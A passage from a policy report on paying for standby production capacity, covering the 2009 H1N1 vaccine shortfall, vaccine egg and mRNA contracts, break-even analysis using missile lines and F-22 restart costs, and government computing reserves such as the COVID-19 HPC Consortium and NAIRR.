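The first doses were ready for patients on October 5, 23 weeks after WHO chose the vaccine strain. (PCAST's summary gives 26 weeks, which does not match its own dates.) Manufacturers saved time by shipping vaccine before finishing sterility tests, which found no contamination. The FDA released the vaccine under its usual rules for seasonal vaccine, without first requiring clinical tests of the immune response. That was a much smaller risk with a familiar product from experienced plants than it would have been with a new vaccine from a plant like Emergent's.

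### Too few doses at the 2009 peak

During the summer, federal officials told the states to expect 120 million to 160 million doses in October. Fewer than 17 million shipped that month, according to GAO's *H1N1 Pandemic Lessons*. The number of states reporting widespread flu peaked at 48 in the last two weeks of October. There wasn't enough vaccine for everyone who wanted it until late December, and by then many people had lost interest. About half of adults had been willing to get vaccinated when the outbreak began, but only about 23 percent did.

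The shortage came mainly from low yields when manufacturers grew the virus in eggs. PCAST found that each egg yielded 0.3 to 0.5 doses of the injected vaccine, compared with the usual two or three. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Paul Perreault, president of the manufacturer CSL Biotherapies, told Congress the early seed virus had produced a third to a half of what the company expected. The promised 120 million doses would have shrunk to between 40 million and 60 million at Perreault's rate, and to between 12 million and 30 million at PCAST's, which is much closer to what happened. Ordering and shipping also took time, so the states did not receive all the finished doses in October.

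Limited filling capacity held back production of the nasal spray, a weakened live vaccine. One egg could supply 75 to 100 doses, but until late October only one line could fill the sprayers. The spray made up just a fifth of the total.

Better yields would have helped a lot, but the schedule was too slow. The second wave began about 18 weeks after officials recognized the need for a vaccine, and the standard schedule would have delivered the first dose two weeks later. PCAST estimated that starting vaccination a month earlier could have saved more than 2,000 lives in this fairly mild pandemic.

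### What governments pay for on top of seasonal sales

A pandemic can start at any time of year, but farmers once supplied vaccine makers with eggs only during the months of seasonal production. In 2004 the United States signed a contract with Aventis Pasteur, later Sanofi Pasteur, for a year-round egg supply. The base contract was worth nearly $10 million, and the plan included backup flocks in case disease struck the hens, according to Infection Control Today.

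In 2009, the contract's extra eggs allowed Sanofi to open a second American production line for the pandemic vaccine, according to HHS's *BARDA Funds Year-Round Egg Supply for Pandemic Flu Vaccine* (2010). HHS renewed the contract in 2010 for $57 million over three years, with enough eggs for a third line. In October 2024, ASPR announced that Sanofi would continue to keep eggs available year-round.

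The 2010 egg contract cost $19 million a year. Officials estimated that it would cost $30 million to $60 million to keep just one of the American centers created in 2012 ready. The egg contract was cheaper because seasonal sales already paid for Sanofi's buildings and staff, so the government had to buy only the off-season eggs.

Governments also pay to enlarge plants. Federal money had doubled two manufacturers' capacity to make the 2009 pandemic vaccine, and GAO reports that the extra space let them start making it while they finished the seasonal vaccine. In 2019 HHS signed a six-year, $226 million contract to raise Sanofi's recombinant vaccine capacity in the United States to nearly 100 million pandemic doses, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). That is at least $2.26 per dose of added capacity, and more if Sanofi already had some of that capacity. An option in the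 contract would give HHS access to production for up to 25 years, according to BioSpace's *HHS Awards Sanofi $226 Million to Expand Flu Vaccine Manufacturing Capabilities*.

Many governments rely on advance purchase agreements, which they sign before a pandemic to secure a share of the vaccine once production begins. Manufacturers have reported agreements with more than 30 countries. An agreement gives a country earlier access to doses, but it does not speed up overall supply unless it also pays for new capacity.

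### H5N1 vaccine orders since 2024

Bird flu gave governments a reason to use these arrangements before a pandemic had begun. By October 2024 the H5N1 virus had infected more than 254 American livestock herds in 14 states and made some people ill. The United States already held bulk vaccine against related viruses, so it could skip the slowest steps and pay companies to put the vaccine into vials. In May 2024 it ordered about 4.8 million doses from CSL Seqirus, another large flu vaccine maker, according to ASPR.

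The government awarded a further $72 million in October for filling and for new bulk antigen. Reuters' *Sanofi, GSK, CSL tapped to expand US bird flu vaccine supply* reports that CSL received $37.9 million, Sanofi $23.4 million and GSK $10.5 million, though CSL Seqirus puts its own award at $34 million. The government expected to have 10 million ready doses by early 2025.

It also bought adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response and can reduce the amount of antigen needed. According to CSL Seqirus, one multi-year award of $121.4 million was to expand the reserve to the equivalent of 40 million doses. That is about $3 a dose, excluding the vaccine itself.

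These stocks could protect farm workers and some medical staff while factories switched over. An H5N1 vaccine would probably require two doses per person, as *Balancing Innovation and Equity* notes, so 10 million doses would cover 5 million people, or about 1.5 percent of Americans. A stored vaccine may also be a poor match for the eventual pandemic virus. The 4.8 million doses from May, for instance, were made from an H5N8 strain.

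The EU's order in 2024 was much smaller. Fifteen countries joined a contract with Seqirus for up to 665,000 doses, mainly for people such as poultry workers and veterinarians. They can buy another 40 million over a maximum of four years, according to the European Commission, which did not announce a price. Finland was to receive the first shipments. The contract is for finished doses, whereas EU FAB reserves manufacturing capacity. Because the option is about 60 times the size of the firm order, its value depends on how quickly Seqirus could fill it while other customers were also placing orders.

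### The American cancellation of mRNA contracts

mRNA vaccines could shorten the wait because making them requires neither a seed virus nor eggs. The United States had been funding several for flu, but in May 2025 HHS revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5, HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine development.

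The August decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists a canceled H5N1 vaccine contract with Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch, and rejected or canceled proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and CSL Seqirus. Both rounds included Moderna's bird flu work, so the two totals may overlap. *Trump Administration to Wind Down mRNA Vaccine Development* (Lee, 2025) reports that BARDA would also start no new mRNA projects. HHS left in place mRNA projects funded by its other offices, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025).

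HHS justified the decision by saying that mRNA vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the department had "reviewed the science, listened to the experts, and acted". Critics disputed the science and warned about the next pandemic. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) cites CNN's reporting that the vaccines protect against severe disease and death from COVID-19. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong", according to AJMC. Peter Hotez said HHS was signaling that companies might no longer be able to rely on federal support for new medical technology.

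The government's reason is weak as an argument about pandemic supply, because a vaccine that lets many people catch a mild infection can still prevent most deaths. Ordinary flu vaccines would also fail a strict test of preventing infection. The American monitoring network estimates that they have prevented 19 to 60 percent of confirmed infections, depending on the season.

The delay from the cancellations is harder to estimate. Taaffe and colleagues expect mRNA production to be faster than current methods, but caution that clinical evaluation of a new type of flu vaccine could take longer during a pandemic. Moderna and others may also continue with private or foreign money. In February 2026 the EU signed three contracts, worth up to €225 million over about eight years, to develop next-generation flu vaccines, according to HaDEA's *New EU4Health contracts signed following pre-commercial procurement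 scheme* (2026). The clearest loss is that the United States will depend longer on eggs, which a bird flu pandemic could make scarce.

### World capacity and falling demand

WHO's latest survey estimates that the world's factories could make 1.53 billion doses of seasonal vaccine a year. They could make far more of a pandemic vaccine, because a seasonal dose now contains antigen from three strains and a pandemic dose would need only one:

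Pandemic doses = seasonal doses × 3 × 2 if the maker has a suitable adjuvant

A plant that can make 100 million three-strain seasonal doses could make 300 million single-strain pandemic doses, or 600 million with an adjuvant. If the new virus required twice the usual amount of antigen, each figure would halve. For plants that report their capacity in four-strain doses, the multiplier is four instead of three. WHO estimates that all 32 manufacturers together could make 8.26 billion doses a year at best and 4.13 billion in the more cautious case.

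Even the best case falls well short of WHO's old goal of being able to give 70 percent of the world two doses, about 11 billion in total, within six months of manufacturers receiving the vaccine virus. As *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* points out, capacity figures also count a full year's output, and that year starts only once a tested strain is ready.

The estimate assumes that no factory is busy making seasonal vaccine, although 13 manufacturers supply both hemispheres and have little time between seasons. It assumes a good supply of eggs, which would be used to make 84 percent of the pandemic doses, but only 44 percent of manufacturers have a procedure for finding eggs or other supplies out of season. It also assumes that the pandemic virus will grow as well as seasonal strains. Taaffe and colleagues write that the 2009 virus did, which is hard to reconcile with the yields that PCAST recorded,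 unless they mean the improved seed virus that came later.

WHO's finding that capacity has barely changed since 2019 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because only 18 of the 32 manufacturers supplied new figures and the researchers reused 2019 numbers for most of the others. Demand has clearly fallen. Manufacturers distributed 679 million doses in 2023, 17 percent fewer than in 2020, according to IFPMA, the international drug industry association. That is less than half of what the factories could make. In the United States, distribution in the 2023–2024 season was about 10 percent lower than in 2019–2020.

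Low profit margins give companies little reason to keep unused lines for long. GAO's *Influenza Vaccine Technologies* cites an estimated margin of about 20 percent on seasonal flu vaccine, compared with 50 to 95 percent for typical pharmaceuticals. The report also shows how quickly supply can change. The United States had three licensed manufacturers in 2004, and when one lost its license, production fell from 87 million doses to 61 million. By the 2010–2011 season, six manufacturers were making more than 160 million doses.

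Closing a seasonal line removes more pandemic doses than seasonal ones. At WHO's average ratio, losing capacity for 100 million seasonal doses would remove about 540 million pandemic doses in the best case and 270 million in the cautious case. The loss would not appear in any government's preparedness budget, because governments never paid for most of the capacity.

Governments can strengthen the base by getting more people vaccinated in ordinary years. When HHS extended its flu vaccine recommendation to everyone over six months old in 2010, it estimated that higher vaccination rates could eventually add $3 billion a year to the market, more than 150 times the yearly cost of the egg contract. Most of that money would pay for protection against seasonal flu, so not all of it counts as the cost of holding surge capacity, but it would also keep production lines open. An egg contract only helps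 a company that still has a line open. If vaccination rates keep falling, governments will have to pay manufacturers directly to keep some lines open, or lose them.

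## How much standby capacity is worth paying for

A government deciding whether to pay for standby capacity has to weigh a guaranteed yearly cost against an uncertain saving. The break-even formula gives only the size of that cost.

### A simple rule

Standby capacity is worth its yearly cost if:

C < p × (R + D × L)

- C is the yearly cost of keeping the capacity ready.
- p is the chance that a crisis begins in any given year.
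- R is the cost of restarting a cold line, which the government avoids.
- D is the number of months of delay avoided.
- L is the loss from each month of delay.

A hypothetical missile line costs $20 million a year to keep warm. Restarting it from cold would cost $150 million and delay production by 30 months, about the time Raytheon expected to need for the Stinger. If the yearly chance of a war is 5 percent, the warm line is worth its cost only if its benefit in a war exceeds $400 million. Avoiding the restart saves $150 million, so the 30 months of delay must cost more than $250 million, or about $8.3 million a month. That is roughly the price of 17 Stingers under the 2022 order.

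At a 1 percent chance of war, the threshold rises to about $62 million a month. At 20 percent, the warm line's expected savings on restart costs alone cover its cost, because a fifth of $150 million is $30 million.

People rarely agree on p, but they may not have to. For the same invented line, the chance of war at which standby starts to pay falls quickly as delay becomes more costly:

| Loss per month of delay | Yearly chance of war at which standby pays |
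|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3% |
| $10 million | 4.4% |
| $100 million | 0.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.07% |

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of war at 1 percent a year and another at 20 percent. If a month's delay costs $10 million, they will disagree about whether to pay for standby capacity. If a month's delay costs $100 million, both should support paying for it, so they don't need to agree on the odds.

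### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the value of what the line makes in quiet years. If $8 million of the $20 million buys missiles the military would have wanted anyway, the holding cost is $12 million, and the threshold at a 5 percent chance of war drops from $8.3 million a month to $3 million.

It also assumes that the line works when it is needed. Multiplying the whole benefit by the chance of success corrects for this. Only about a quarter of the vaccine Emergent made in Baltimore was usable. If the chance of success were also one in four, the threshold at 5 percent would rise to about $48 million a month.

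Discounting, which gives less weight to money in later years, makes little difference to a fee that a government can stop paying at any time. It matters more if the government must first build the plant. With a discount rate r, and counting benefits only until the first crisis:

Most worth paying up front = (p × (R + D × L) − C) / (r + p)

If a month's delay costs $20 million, the chance of war is 5 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent, the hypothetical line would justify spending up to about $194 million on construction.

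L is the hardest number to estimate. It should cover only the harm that the line's own output would prevent, not all the harm the war causes. A line that can barely expand, like Javelin's before 2024, prevents much less harm than its customer may assume. For weapons, the rule is probably most useful in reverse. Officials can calculate the threshold, then judge whether a month without the missile would be worse than that.

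### The F-22 and the price of a gap

The F-22 fighter is a good case for estimating R, because the Air Force commissioned a comparison before the line closed. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, published the results in *Ending F-22A Production* (2010). It compared three ways of building 75 more aircraft. The Air Force could keep buying 20 a year, slow the line to five a year for three years before speeding up again, or stop buying for two years and restart. The costs are in 2008 dollars:

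| Option | Aircraft bought each year from 2010 | Closing and restart costs | Average cost per aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued production | 20, 20, 20, 15 | $79m | $173m | $13.0bn |
| Warm production | 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 20, 10 | $111m | $213m | $16.0bn |
| Shutdown and restart | 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 20, 20 | $513m | $227m | $17.0bn |

RAND's text gives the penalty as 30 percent for warm production and 40 percent for a restart. Those figures match totals that include inflation, which makes later aircraft look more expensive. In constant dollars, the penalties are about 23 and 31 percent.

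The researchers built the estimate from a learning curve, which describes how workers need fewer hours for each aircraft as they gain experience:

Hours per aircraft = A × n^(ln b / ln 2) × q^(ln c / ln 2)

Here A is the hours for the first aircraft, n is the aircraft's place in the production run and q is the number bought that year. Doubling n cuts hours to a fraction b of their previous level, and doubling q cuts them to a fraction c. RAND set c for the airframe at 0.89, based on other aircraft programs, so halving the yearly order raises airframe hours by about 12 percent.

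RAND used seven earlier restarts to estimate how much learning is lost during a production gap. On average, factory workers restarted as if they had built only 13.6 percent of the earlier aircraft. After the 183 F-22s in RAND's analysis, they would restart at roughly the 25th. If hours per aircraft fell by 10 percent with each doubling of the number built, an illustrative rate, the first aircraft after the gap would take about 35 percent more hours than the last one before it. Workers also learned more slowly after a restart.

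A restart budget can badly understate R. Pausing and restarting the line would have cost $434 million, but the total for 75 aircraft would have been $4 billion higher than with continued production, mostly because each aircraft would have cost more.

Lockheed Martin and Boeing would not let RAND survey their suppliers, so their own managers rated the risks. The managers expected few suppliers to close during a two-year production gap, but thought nearly half would probably have to requalify their products. Replacing the source of a complex system could take up to five years. These are opinions from companies that wanted the line to continue. Pratt & Whitney, which made the fighter's engine, expected fewer than 5 percent of its suppliers to need requalification.

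The comparison favors a warm line less than it may appear to, because the savings depended on a larger order. Slow production would have saved only $1 billion compared with a restart, and only if the Air Force went on to buy all 75 aircraft. RAND did not estimate how likely that was. It estimated that the 15 aircraft from the slow years would cost more than double the current price, a premium of at least $2 billion that the Air Force would have wasted if the larger order never came. On cost alone, warm production was therefore the better choice only if the order was at least twice as likely to come as not. The Air Force never placed the order, and production ended at 187 aircraft.

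#### Keeping the tools

The Air Force chose a smart shutdown instead. In *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011), RAND estimated that keeping all the government's production tools, rather than only those needed for repairs, would add a one-time cost of $17 million and about $150,000 a year after that. Even a small chance of a restart would justify that expense.

But tools are a small part of what a restart needs. Even with every tool in storage, RAND expected 75 new aircraft to cost $233 million each, compared with $183 million if production had never stopped. It estimated the one-off cost of restarting at $307 million.

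Five years later the Air Force estimated the one-off cost of restarting F-22 production at $9.9 billion. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) published the study in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* after a freedom of information request. About 95 percent of the tooling had survived, and refurbishing it would have cost only $228 million. The largest item was $5.8 billion to redesign four subsystems, including the radar and the engine, which were no longer in production. Requalifying suppliers would have cost another $1.2 billion. The old factory space was gone or in use for other programs, such as the F-35.

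The two estimates cover different work. The later one was for 194 aircraft and included government costs and a reserve for unknown redesigns. Rogoway and Trevithick thought the figure oddly high and suspected that the Air Force, which feared for its F-35 budget, had decided on the answer beforehand. Heather Wilson, then Air Force secretary, gave a range of $7 billion to $10 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. Even if the true cost was half of $7 billion, it had grown more than tenfold. R can grow over time, and in a product full of electronics it can grow much faster than the cost of storing the tools.

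### The value of vaccine capacity

Economists have a much better estimate of L for pandemics than anyone has for missiles. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) started from the International Monetary Fund's forecast that COVID-19 would reduce world output by about $500 billion a month. They doubled that figure to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling, then modeled how quickly different amounts of factory capacity would end the losses.

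If the world could make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year (a course is a full set of doses for one person), with half of that capacity ready in January 2021 and half in April, the capacity would have been worth an estimated $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per yearly course. This average overstates the value of adding more, because each extra billion courses was worth about half as much as the one before. Another billion would have been worth $989 billion if it was ready in April and $576 billion if it was ready in July. Even in July, that is $576 per course, when manufacturers were charging $6 to $40.

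The difference between April and July puts L at about $138 a month for each course of yearly capacity. With a 1 percent yearly chance of such a pandemic, a government should be willing to pay up to $1.38 a year per course for each month of delay it expects to avoid. The EU's standby fee is a little over a dollar a year for a two-dose course, so it pays for itself if the reserve saves about one month. Officials thought each American center needed $30 million to $60 million a year. Counting only the 50 million doses in its contract, a center would have had to save one or two months to justify that expense. If a plant had only a one-in-four chance of working, it would have to save four times as many months when it did work.

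These benefits go to the whole world, so a single country would recover less. They also apply to a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 in which vaccines work and remain scarce.

#### A global program

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, examined what the world should build before the next pandemic. They used a dataset of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often an epidemic becomes large, and data from the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. From these they estimated a yearly chance of about 1 percent for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They put the expected loss from pandemics of all sizes at $712 billion a year in deaths, lost output and lost schooling, with deaths making up nearly three-quarters of the total.

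Their program would spend $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year on upkeep to hold capacity for 24 billion courses a year. It needs far more than one course per person because it aims to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months, and much of the capacity would be committed to vaccines that fail. Compared with waiting for the pandemic and then building as fast as possible, including for vaccines still in trials, the program would finish about seven months sooner. It would add $539 billion in benefits and $35 billion in costs, for a net gain of $504 billion, counting only the next serious pandemic.

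The result barely depends on the odds. Halving the chance of a pandemic still leaves a gain of $293 billion, and the chance would have to fall by a factor of 20 before waiting was better. Other forecasts are higher. *Global health 2050* cites a study that puts the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years at almost one in four, or nearly 3 percent a year. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites a forecast of three such pandemics a century. Like the two advisers, people at either end of this range should make the same purchase.

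The cost estimate is less certain. The model assumes that governments will recover 70 percent of their spending by renting the capacity to drug companies between pandemics. That may be too high, because the 24 billion courses are in addition to what the world normally needs, and companies such as BioNTech have been closing plants for lack of demand. Without any rental income, the gain would fall to about $400 billion.

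The upkeep estimate may also be too low. At $5 billion a year, it comes to about 20 cents per course, and the EU pays roughly five times that. At the EU's price, the program would cost about $25 billion a year. With the study's discount rate and pandemic odds, the gain would shrink to roughly $100 billion, and to less if governments also had to pay for new factories.

A smaller program is a safer choice. Half the capacity would still produce $303 billion of the $504 billion gain, because the first courses go to the people most at risk. The evidence for holding some vaccine capacity in reserve is very strong, much stronger than the evidence for holding enough capacity for 24 billion courses.

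Countries don't need to wait for a global agreement. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone and Brazil $15 billion. A country with its own reserve would also compete less for scarce supplies in a pandemic. This would help other countries, so each has some incentive to let the others pay.

### Warm line, stockpile, smart shutdown or standby fee

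A warm line is one way to prepare for a surge in demand, and often not the cheapest. The best choice depends on how long the product keeps, how often its design changes and how soon a crisis would require it.

| Instrument | Speed in a crisis | If the product expires | If the design changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Immediate, until it runs out | Needs regular replacement | Old stock may become useless |
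| Warm line | Weeks or months for the first extra units, longer for a large increase | Little effect | Engineers can update the product as they go |
| Standby fee | Months, depending on how fast the plant can switch | Little effect on capacity, but stored materials expire | Works if the plant's ordinary business keeps up with the technology |
| Smart shutdown | Often years | Little effect on tools, but stored materials may expire | Restart costs can grow very large |

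A stockpile is usually cheaper than standby capacity for a durable product with a stable design. If a mask costs $1 and keeps for ten years, holding it costs about 10 cents a year plus storage. If it keeps for only two years, the cost rises to about 50 cents a year plus storage, and a standby fee may be cheaper.

Stockpiles and warm lines also work well together, because the stock has to last only until the line catches up. Suppose a war would use 100 missiles a month. A cold line that takes 30 months to deliver requires a stock of 3,000, but a warm line that can meet demand after six months requires only 600. The government should count the savings from buying 2,400 fewer missiles as a benefit of the warm line. Those savings depend on the line reaching 100 a month within six months, which a line at its minimum sustaining rate usually can't do.

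A smart shutdown suits a product that the government will probably never need again, or one whose parts will stay on the market. It costs so little that it makes sense as a fallback even when a restart is unlikely. The Army's old ammunition plants fit this description better than the F-22 did, because shells don't contain radar that can become obsolete.

A standby fee is the best value when a company already makes something similar for other customers. The buyer should contract for capacity rather than a number of doses. Castillo and colleagues point out that a company paid a fixed price per dose earns the same whether it delivers in three months or a year, so it can save money by building a smaller plant. A contract for doses may also just move one country ahead of another in the same queue, whereas added capacity speeds up the whole queue. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey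 and colleagues likewise conclude that buyers who want speed should fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while leaving the manufacturer some reward for success.

To guard against another failure like Emergent's, Glennerster and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to use their reserved lines for other vaccines.

### Yearly costs and invisible success

Standby capacity can pass the test easily and still be hard to keep in a budget. With a 5 percent yearly chance of war, the hypothetical missile line has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without being needed. If that happens, it will have cost $200 million, and critics could truthfully say it was never needed.

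A decade without a war is weak evidence that the risk of war is low. Suppose an official starts out thinking that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 1 percent. After ten years without a war, the official should still see about a 40 percent chance that the higher figure is correct. If a month's delay costs $100 million, the line is worth keeping at either level of risk.

The officials in charge have more reason to cancel the line than the odds alone justify. An official with a four-year term who cancels it saves $80 million and has an 81 percent chance of leaving office before anyone needs it. Keeping it earns little credit even in a war, because people don't notice a shortage that never happens. *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance* compares the usual pattern in epidemics to a "fire drill", in which governments rush to respond to each new disease and then do nothing as the threat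 recedes.

New buildings, like those of the American vaccine centers, are easier to fund than upkeep because somebody can take credit when they open. A multi-year contract with a cancellation charge makes upkeep harder to cut, but it also makes a bad contract harder to leave. Regular production tests would help with both problems by giving a legislature visible results in a quiet year and showing it when to stop paying.

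## Reserved computing power for governments

In March 2020 the United States assembled a temporary reserve of computing power in about two weeks, although it had paid nobody to keep one ready. The supercomputers and cloud data centers already existed but were busy with other work, so organizers mainly had to persuade their owners to free up capacity. Officials have since tried to create a standing reserve but have made little progress.

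### The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium

*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account, written by people who helped run the consortium. IBM began discussing the idea with computing specialists on March 11. Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, took it to the White House on March 17, and the president announced the consortium on March 22. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26. By May 15, 50 projects were active, according to slides from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

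The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Membership grew to 43 organizations, with more than 600 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and over 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI work. Each member agreed to a short statement that it would provide machines and expertise free of charge and at its own risk, but members signed no formal contract with one another.

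These totals count the full capacity of the machines that researchers could apply to use, but the owners gave up much less than that. For example, NERSC, an Energy Department computing center, initially set aside up to 1.25 million node hours on its Cori supercomputer (a node is roughly one server). Cori had about 12,000 nodes, so the offer was equivalent to using the whole machine for a little over four days.

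One committee of scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, technical feasibility, need for a supercomputer and required resources, and on the team's experience. A second committee matched the approved projects to machines. Researchers then had to sign an agreement with the machine's owner. Organizers had expected this step to be slow, but it typically took a day or two.

The consortium could move this fast because NSF already ran an online system that handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year. Its staff adapted the system for COVID-19 proposals within days. The system was in effect a warm production line for processing requests, though Brase and colleagues don't use that term.

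The consortium supported more than 115 projects, with respectable scientific results. One project identified approved drugs that blocked the live virus in laboratory tests. A team at Duke University modeled how patients with different lungs could share a ventilator, then applied for emergency authorization from the FDA. But Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care could have saved lives soonest, but they did less well than basic research because medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to obtain, and the consortium had weak links to hospitals and emergency agencies. The consortium also accepted only work that researchers could publish openly, which put off companies developing drugs.

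More chips would not have fixed any of these problems. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, argued that the country also needed clean, current data and experts on call.

### The 2021 blueprint and what became of it

The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, set out a plan for a permanent version of the consortium in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The council found that the consortium had overloaded its staff and delayed other research by diverting machines to pandemic work. It wanted agreements with computer owners before the next crisis, written rules for starting and ending an activation, and at least one exercise a year. It also wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work such as cybersecurity and drug development.

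The council estimated that a program office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. The main expense would be hardware, because agencies would buy about 20 percent more computing capacity than they needed for ordinary work. They would use the extra capacity in quiet times, and in return the operators of their machines would have to give up a much larger share in an emergency. An agency that spends $200 million a year on computing would spend another $40 million, and get more research and an emergency claim on perhaps half of its machines.

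Progress since then has been slow. Twenty experts spent August 21, 2024, discussing how the reserve would respond to a huge gas leak in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They came from agencies such as NASA and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and from a few universities, according to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025). Cohen and Patel, who organized the exercise, wrote in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024) that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity".

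Almost three years after the blueprint, participants still could not say which emergencies the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, far too many to activate the reserve for each one, but a reserve kept for emergencies on the scale of COVID-19 would almost never be used. Participants also disagreed about whether agencies should sign agreements with each other or with the reserve. They worried more about legal authority, which can take an agency months to obtain, than about technical problems.

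The reserve has a pilot program office whose members include the Army, the National Institutes of Health, NSF and the Energy Department's Office of Science. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists no activity after a workshop in March 2025. As of early December 2026, no announcement had surfaced that the reserve had opened or run a test on real machines.

### What governments can call on in late 2026

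American public computing has grown quickly, but mostly for everyday research. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program began as a two-year pilot in 2024 and is becoming permanent. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners.

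The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run its operations center on a five-year, $35 million award. The award covers management and coordination, not machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million program will start with ten regional hubs (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026).

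NAIRR is small by commercial standards. The only available figure for its total capacity is about 3.8 exaflops, from a company blog post, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, it is roughly the output of 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to NSF, one private partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million H100 hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year.

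The Energy Department owns far larger machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has about 38,000 GPUs, and Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, has about 64,000. Oak Ridge's newer Lux system went live by November 2026 as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The department plans two more at Los Alamos (Department of Energy, 2026, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*). Gil, who proposed the 2020 consortium, heads the Genesis Mission and has disputed accounts that his office diverted research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

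Argonne has the most ambitious plan, a center with 100,000 GPUs financed largely by private investors (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Investors will expect to sell much of that capacity. If the government wants the right to take it over in an emergency, it would be wise to include that right in the first contract, because adding it later would mean buying it back from tenants.

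Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in full in July 2025 with 5,448 GPUs, and the older Dawn system in Cambridge, with about 1,000. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. In the EU, a joint public body called EuroHPC helps fund supercomputers in member states and receives a share of their computing time. The largest is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GPUs.

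#### How full the machines are and who can jump the queue

None of these systems keeps a large reserve idle. Few occupancy rates are published, but requests for computing time give some idea of demand. At Australia's Pawsey center, one group of government and university users asked for 1.6 times the available time on ordinary processors and 1.4 times the available GPU time, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. An emergency user at a center like that would almost certainly displace another user.

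The clearest rule is in the EU's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC, which instructs the executive director to grant direct access to supercomputers, at the EU's request, to projects that provide essential support in health, climate or other emergencies. The rule covers the EU's share of each machine, and member states control the rest.

The American arrangements rely more on discretion. Directors of the Energy Department's largest computing centers control about a tenth of their centers' computing time, and the stated purposes of a separate allocation program include national emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, has advertised its priority access to the national computing resource, but this is a standing privilege for the institute rather than a general rule for emergencies.

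NAIRR's ordinary process is too slow for a crisis. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers who applied by the 15th of a month would typically hear back by the end of the following month. That is at least six weeks, compared with two days for the consortium's first project.

### Whether the government could put its orders first at a cloud company

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Several points are settled by the text of the act and its regulations:

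- The power covers services and facilities as well as materials.
- "National defense" includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the customer need not be the military.
- The work must belong to a program that the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security Department has found necessary for national defense.
- A company that breaks another contract because it obeyed a priority order is protected from claims for damages.
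- In an emergency, the government can demand an answer within hours instead of the usual 10 or 15 working days.

A company may reject an order for a service it does not supply, and it must not accept a delivery date it cannot meet. A new order cannot displace an earlier one of equal priority, so two agencies that both wanted GPUs could end up competing under the same law.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the act covers rented computing power. It probably does, because renting out servers is a service in the ordinary sense and the act defines services broadly. It is less clear how far the government could go. Asking Amazon to serve a federal agency before its next new customer is an ordinary priority order, but forcing it to switch off a hospital's or a bank's servers to make room would be much harder to defend. A company could also argue that general scientific research is too far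 removed from national defense.

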